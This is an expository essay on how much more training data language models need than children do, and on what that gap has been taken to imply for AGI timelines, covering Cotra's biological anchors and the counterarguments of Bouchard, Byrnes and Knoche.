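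Changing the network's design has helped less. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser describe a network that runs the same block of weights up to 24 times, which adds computation without adding many parameters. Trained on 10 million words, it averaged 46.2 on three tests, compared with 45.1 for the best standard model. They also found that as standard models grew, their grammar scores soon leveled off, but their knowledge of the properties of things kept improving. A brain-sized network might therefore improve a model's memory for facts more than its grammar.

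### How much of the gap remains

If q0's saving carried over to GPT-3, GPT-3 would have needed about 23 billion tokens, or 174 times a child's 100 million words. Multiplying that saving by 2.8, the largest estimate of what unlimited parameters would add, would reduce the gap to about 60 to 1. This overstates the combined saving, because ensembles already get some of the benefit of more parameters. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats strong weight decay, ensembling and early training on artificial data as competing answers to the same shortage of text, so their savings may overlap too.

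It is also unclear whether such savings would hold at GPT-3's scale. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the savings would stay about the same with more data. But Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that repeating and paraphrasing text helps less as models grow and as real text becomes more plentiful. Their models had at most 600 million parameters and they didn't test ensembles, so both findings may be correct. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also found that the estimated savings from the same method depended on which scaling law was used for the comparison, though the differences generally shrank with more data.

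A large saving in data can come from a modest improvement in loss. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gives this formula for standard training with unlimited computing power, where $D$ is in billions of tokens:

$$L = 1.89 + \frac{1.30}{D^{0.23}}$$

By this formula, a method that cuts the data needed by a factor of 5.17 has to reduce the data penalty by only 31%. To cut it by a factor of 2,250, a method would have to reduce the penalty by 83%. That is still far beyond anything in the table, but less remote than it seems from the ratio of 2,250.

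### Why developers used more text instead

Until recently, developers had little reason to use less text, because computing power was the main cost and the web supplied plenty of data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the field had been using too little text. Their Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size that had used the same computing power but only 300 billion tokens.

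By the corrected formula, the model that matched GPT-3's loss with the least computation would have had about 41 billion parameters and trained on about 780 billion tokens. It would have needed about 40% less computation than GPT-3 but 2.6 times as much text. It would have been a better choice for a company paying for chips, but even less data-efficient than GPT-3 when compared with a child.

Smaller models are also cheaper to run, so developers often train a small model on far more text than would be compute-optimal. Kim and colleagues mention models trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Part of the data gap in current models therefore comes from a deliberate choice to use more data in exchange for lower running costs. It is hard to judge how large that part is. This choice doesn't explain GPT-3's gap, because GPT-3 was trained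 on few tokens for its size.

Better text has probably brought larger gains than better learning methods. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, have cut training computation by less than a factor of ten. As a check, he considers nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at about one six-hundredth of the cost. He suggests that better data might account for a factor of eight, cheaper hardware for six, better learning algorithms for five and more efficient use of the hardware for 2.5. These are guesses, and Byrnes says he isn't an expert on the subject.

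The incentive to use text more efficiently seems to have grown in 2026. Kim and colleagues had pointed out that web text grows by about 3% a year while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. Mandal and colleagues now describe training on several passes over the same text as "becoming the standard", and Qin and colleagues also think computing power is outgrowing the supply of good text. However, the experiments in these papers used small models, and the leading companies rarely publish their training methods. Patel, also writing in 2026, wasn't sure sample efficiency had improved much at all.

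Companies that start economizing on training text won't necessarily have to give up cheap models. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate new text, then trained a single model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The single model was one-eighth the size of the ensemble but kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

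## What the gap was taken to imply for AGI timelines

The data gap entered AGI forecasting within weeks of GPT-3's release. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, was finishing a report on when AI might transform the economy. She decided that a machine would need vastly more experience than a person, rather than about as much, which put her median date in the 2050s. Some writers have since concluded from the same gap that AGI is further off than that, and others that it could come suddenly and on cheap hardware.

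### Cotra's anchors

Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, not AGI. In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined it as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. A system could meet that definition without being able to do everything people do.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), she estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody could afford them. Nobody had trained one, so she took her starting points, or anchors, from biology. She gave each a weight according to how plausible she found it:

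| Anchor | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what a brain does between birth and age 32 | $10^{28}$, after adjustments | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $3\times10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | $3\times10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
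| Evolution: what all animal brains have ever done | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | 10% |

The three neural network anchors take the size of the model from the brain, but take the amount of data from experience with machine learning:

$$\text{training operations} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, and $P$ is its number of parameters. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points it needs. Cotra set $\alpha$ at about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points. $H$ is the effective horizon length, the number of seconds of experience in one data point. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months for learning to master new skills, because the model gets feedback only after the whole attempt.

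Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform $10^{16}$ operations a second, ten times her estimate for the brain. Dividing her median estimates of training computation by that rate gives the amount of experience she expected a model to need. With a short horizon, it is about $10^{15}$ seconds, or a million 32-year lifetimes. With a medium horizon, it is three billion lifetimes. She expected the data gap to grow far wider than GPT-3's before transformative AI arrived, and most of the wait in her forecast was for computers cheap enough to process all that experience. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarizes the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

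### GPT-3 and the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the only one that assumes a machine could learn roughly as efficiently as a person. Cotra estimated that a brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, and that a person needs about a billion seconds to reach full productivity:

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24}\ \text{operations}.$$

On Cotra's estimate, the computation a person's brain does in a lifetime would have cost around $10 million at 2020 prices. According to *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), GPT-3's training took $3.14\times10^{23}$ operations, about a third as many. The essay's range for the brain runs from a hundredth of Cotra's figure to a hundred times it, so GPT-3 may have used anywhere from 30 times a person's lifetime computation to a 300th of it. On the central estimate, OpenAI had already used about a third of a lifetime's computation without building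 anything close to a general intelligence.

GPT-3 and the brain use similar total amounts of computation, but GPT-3 spreads its total over far more experience. A person reading at normal speed would take 100 billion seconds to read 300 billion tokens, which Cotra counted as about 100 lifetimes. (The gap in words is much larger, at 2,250 to one, because her count assumes nonstop reading from birth to age 32.) By this count, GPT-3 had about 100 times as much experience as a person and used about a 300th as much computation on each second of it.

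Cotra took this as a reason not to expect $10^{24}$ operations to be enough to train a transformative system. She multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000, a number she called somewhat arbitrary. Her first reason was that existing models needed far more than one lifetime of data. Besides GPT-3, she pointed to OpenAI's Dota 2 program, which needed 200 lifetimes of data, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which needed 10,000. Her other reasons were that babies may start with useful expectations from evolution and that human inventions tend to take far more resources to make than their natural counterparts.

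She then made a separate adjustment based on economics. If companies could already afford enough computation for a transformative system, somebody would probably have built one, or at least made a great deal of money trying. So she ruled out anything below AlphaStar's $10^{23}$ operations and reduced the probability of anything up to $10^{27}$, which removed about 30% of the anchor's probability. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5%, again citing the many examples that models need.

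### Why some forecasters dropped the discount

In 2022, after Google presented PaLM, a much more capable language model, some forecasters who had adopted Cotra's framework began discounting the lifetime anchor less. They thought the economic argument got weaker as models improved. It is reasonable to infer that affordable training runs can't be enough when models are nearly useless, but once models can explain jokes and write code, a better training method might be all that is missing. In-context learning had also become common, so it no longer seemed obvious that models needed thousands of examples for everything.

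Others replied that bees can learn from a few examples too, so this ability is weak evidence of how close a system is to general intelligence. One of them suggested that a better test is whether a model that is good at short tasks becomes good at long ones with little further training, as people do. It should if the lifetime view is right, but on the neural network view, long tasks need far more data of their own. Models have since progressed from tasks that take a person seconds to tasks that take hours. But developers have also trained them heavily on longer tasks, so this doesn't show that they needed little further training.

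Byrnes objected to the discount for a different reason. He expects AGI to come from an algorithm much like the brain's, which would presumably need about as much data as a brain does. The amount of text GPT-3 needed would then be a result of its design and would tell us nothing about how much computation it takes to train AGI. Cotra, by contrast, was asking what researchers could do with the methods of 2020 and a few years' work. If Byrnes is right, the lifetime anchor gives a good estimate of the computation required, but it is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because that depends on when somebody finds the algorithm.

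### Cotra's revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She had seen little evidence that models were approaching human sample efficiency, but she no longer thought they needed to.

In 2020, Cotra pictured a system that could do nearly all scientific work, and she thought it would need to learn new skills quickly. Two years later, she thought automating most of AI research and engineering would be enough. She reasoned that coding provides plenty of data and quick feedback, so models that learned inefficiently could still become good at it. They could then speed up AI research, and more efficient learners would come later. Cotra had therefore come to reject the fourth premise of the argument against AGI, that a system must learn about as efficiently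 as people do, for the first transformative systems.

She also said what would change her mind about efficiency. One example was a model that had trained on other video games and learned to play an unfamiliar one decently after a few hours of experience. Another was a model that performed well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person meets in a lifetime. The BabyLM models have since met this second condition for grammar, but not for learning a task from a prompt. She didn't count a model that translates a sentence after two examples, because a bilingual person would understand that task at once.

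The scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues moved her slightly toward later dates. It implied that data should grow in proportion to a model's size, faster than she had assumed, so a brain-sized model would need even more data. A reader of the update argued that the same result could point to earlier dates. An animal can get more data only by living longer or sensing faster, so evolution may have made brains much larger than they would be if data were easier to get. A company with plenty of text could then match a brain with a much smaller model. On this argument, the data gap is a reason to expect AGI sooner, because using data inefficiently might be the cheapest way to build it.

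*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, attributes the error in Cotra's forecast mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result, rather than to sample efficiency. She estimated about 30% a year, and Epoch AI's later data suggest about 200%. Combined with cheaper chips, bigger budgets and longer training runs, the faster progress made effective computing power grow 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold assumed in a 2023 version of her model. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of almost 700. Putting Epoch's figures into the 2023 version moves its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

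The retrospective also finds that the choice of anchors hardly affected the median. Keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same median date as the full mixture. So the argument over the lifetime anchor mattered mainly for the estimated probability of AGI arriving very early.

Epoch's figure for algorithmic progress measures savings in computation, which don't require better sample efficiency. A developer can save computation by training a smaller model on more text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Cotra's forecast could therefore be twenty years too late even if models had become no better at learning from a given amount of data.

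### Bouchard: nobody knows how to close the gap

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, draws the most pessimistic conclusion from the gap. Bouchard holds that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from little data, and that a large collection of slowly learned skills doesn't qualify. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 well below one in 1,000.

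The main example is AlphaStar, which practised for 60,000 years of game time. Bouchard generously allows a professional player 23 years of practice, which still makes people more than 2,500 times faster at learning. Knoche, working from AlphaStar's published training details, gets only 13,300 years, which would reduce the ratio to about 580. Strong players also seemed to learn AlphaStar's habits and beat it in later games, while AlphaStar couldn't adjust to them.

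Bouchard gives five reasons why more data and computing power won't make up for slow learning:

- Expanding reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take more electricity than the world generates.
- Models can't learn from video the way they learn from text.
- Many skills leave few records. Psychotherapy sessions are private, for example, so there is little for a model to train on.
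- Most jobs keep changing, and a model that needs thousands of examples can't keep up.
- Models don't generalize. Bouchard wrote that no language model had ever produced a correct and new idea in any scientific field.

The last of these is out of date, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics about a year later. The third and fourth are much stronger and match what Patel and Epoch AI's staff found when they looked at ordinary work.

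The conclusion about dates also depends on nobody finding a more efficient method in the next few years. Bouchard argues that we have no particular reason to expect one soon, or to expect one without warning. But Bouchard also says that nobody knows when researchers will solve such problems, and that uncertainty can't justify so much confidence. One chance in 1,000 over seven years is about one in 7,000 a year. To defend a number that low, Bouchard would need evidence that the solution is many years away, such as a long series of steps researchers must complete first.

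The conclusion also depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI has to learn quickly, an inefficient learner doesn't qualify, even if it can do most jobs. Most of the arguments about GPT-3 instead define AGI as a system able to do the full range of human cognitive work. On that definition, Bouchard has to show that slow learning would prevent a system from doing some of that work. The points about missing records and changing jobs support this, but they support a claim about particular kinds of work more than a prediction of when AGI will arrive.

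### Byrnes: the brain proves that a better algorithm exists

Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that current systems lack something fundamental, but draws the opposite conclusion about risk. Brains learn from little data, so an algorithm that can do this must exist. Once researchers find it, they might need very little hardware to run it. He guesses that AGI with human abilities and speed will need only "one consumer gaming GPU", even for training from scratch. In that case AGI could arrive suddenly, and governments couldn't prevent it by controlling large data centers.

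He has said that he bases his expectation of such low costs more on his own estimate of how much useful computation the brain does than on sample efficiency. An algorithm can save data without saving computation. The q0 system, for example, saved data by going over the same text hundreds of times.

Byrnes's argument depends heavily on his estimate of how much computation the brain does, as a rough calculation shows. A gaming chip performs on the order of $10^{14}$ operations a second. If a person's brain performs $10^{24}$ operations by the age of 32, as Cotra assumed, the chip would need about 300 years to match it. If only a hundredth of those operations are useful, the chip would need about three years. So Byrnes's argument works only if imitating the brain takes much less computation than Cotra thought, and the data gap provides no evidence about that.

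We also can't infer from the existence of an efficient learner when anyone will build another. People could see from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before the first powered airplane flew in 1903. Byrnes gives reasons to think the missing algorithm differs in kind from today's. For instance, people keep learning throughout their lives and plan using a model of the world. Those reasons make it plausible that discovering the algorithm would bring a sudden jump, but they are compatible with a discovery in 2028 or in 2060.

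### Knoche: neither conclusion follows

Knoche wrote his 2026 essay partly to answer both of them. He thinks most of the gap disappears in a fair comparison, and that researchers already know roughly how to reduce the rest. His main candidate is model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict the results of its actions and then uses those predictions to practise in simulation. EfficientZero V2, which works this way, beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play per game. Another such program, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings, without playing the game during training.

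Because this imagining takes computing power, Knoche expects better sample efficiency to require more computation, which counts against Byrnes's argument about a gaming chip. He estimates that training an AGI would take at least a thousand times as much computation as the best gaming chip could manage. He also disagrees with Bouchard, arguing that a few known components, such as better world models and a way to keep learning after training, would be enough without a wholly new approach. He thinks models could automate a great many jobs even if they always remained 100 times less efficient than people.

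Knoche's argument depends on those parts working outside games, and he acknowledges that nobody has built a general world model on the scale of a large language model. The method's Atari results are also uneven. On Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, EfficientZero V2 scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for a person. Knoche also attributes part of the gap to the brain's size, but the scaling laws suggest that size can explain only a little of it. He makes a good case that the gap doesn't prove a major discovery is missing, but he hasn't ruled out that one is.

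### When the text runs out

Inefficient learning affects AGI timelines most directly through the supply of text. A model that needs thousands of times more language than a child can keep improving by training on human writing only until the new text runs out. If that happened, the approach would hit a limit like the one in LeCun's comparison with an airplane that can't reach the moon.

Early estimates of the supply of training text were much too low. In 2022, a reader commenting on Cotra's update cited nostalgebraist's estimate that all the public text available for training came to 3.2 trillion tokens. Cotra's median model would need 22 trillion data points. By 2025, developers had trained open models on 36 to 40 trillion tokens, although some of these came from images or other models' output.

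Epoch AI made a more careful forecast in 2024. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032.

The growth of training sets gives a similar answer. They went from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens in 2020 to about 40 trillion in 2025, or roughly 2.7 times as much each year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in 2027. If the true stock were 1,000 trillion, they would reach it only about a year later. Likewise, if a method makes each token $s$ times as useful and training sets grow by a factor of $g$ a year, it delays the shortage by

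$$\frac{\log s}{\log g}\ \text{years}.$$

With $g$ at 2.7, the fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues estimated for unlimited ensembles would delay a text shortage by about 20 months, and the 12.9-fold saving from q0 would delay it by two and a half years. A shortage is hard to postpone for long if developers keep increasing their use of text this quickly, but they could slow down.

Because of synthetic data, running out of human text would slow progress much more in some fields than in others. Developers can get more out of the same text by having a model rewrite existing documents, though this takes more computation. They can also have a model solve problems that a computer can check. The checker adds information that wasn't in the text, and the supply of this data is limited mainly by how much computing power developers will pay for. Neither method helps much with Bouchard's psychotherapist,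 because there are few transcripts to rewrite and no automatic way to check whether a session went well.

We can't predict when AGI will arrive from the supply of training data alone, because nobody knows how much data AGI requires. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* put the requirement for matching the brain at between $10^{12}$ and $10^{26}$ data points. Developers have already passed the lower figure, but the upper one is more than 300 billion times Epoch's estimate of the whole stock of data.

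### The forecasts and the record

Only Cotra published her forecasts early enough to be tested against events from 2020 to 2026. Bouchard wrote near the end of this period and Knoche in 2026, so for them, as for Byrnes, the table shows what their reasoning would have led someone to expect in 2020.

| Position | What it implied for 2020 to 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra in 2020 | Steady progress, with transformative AI unlikely before the 2030s | Steady progress, but much faster |
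| Cotra in 2022 | Coding improves first, through models that still learn inefficiently | Coding improved very quickly, and the gap remained |
| Bouchard | Better scores on fixed tests, but no original ideas and no adapting to new situations | Some original results, and continued trouble with unfamiliar work |
| Byrnes | No AGI until somebody finds a different algorithm | Nobody has announced one, and large data centers brought large gains |
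| Knoche | Fast progress where answers are easy to check, and savings in data that cost computation | Both |

Cotra's 2022 position did best, because it was on record in advance and distinguished what models could do from how efficiently they learned. Models' training text has grown more than a hundredfold since 2020, so we would expect them to perform better even if their learning efficiency had never changed. Their progress over that period is therefore not evidence that they now learn as people do.

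The record counts against Bouchard's claims that scaling was close to exhausted and that models can't produce new ideas. It is more favorable to the claim about adapting to change. It barely tests Byrnes's view, which is compatible with any amount of progress by language models short of AGI and with any date for the discovery he expects. Knoche's view fits the record well, but he wrote after most of the results were known.

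More recent forecasts rely much less on comparisons with the brain. Cotra now works at METR, a research group that measures how long tasks take human experts and tests whether models can do them. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that her January 2026 predictions about software engineering already felt much too conservative a month later. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's results for newer models. By his definition, an AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, regardless of how much text the system was trained on.
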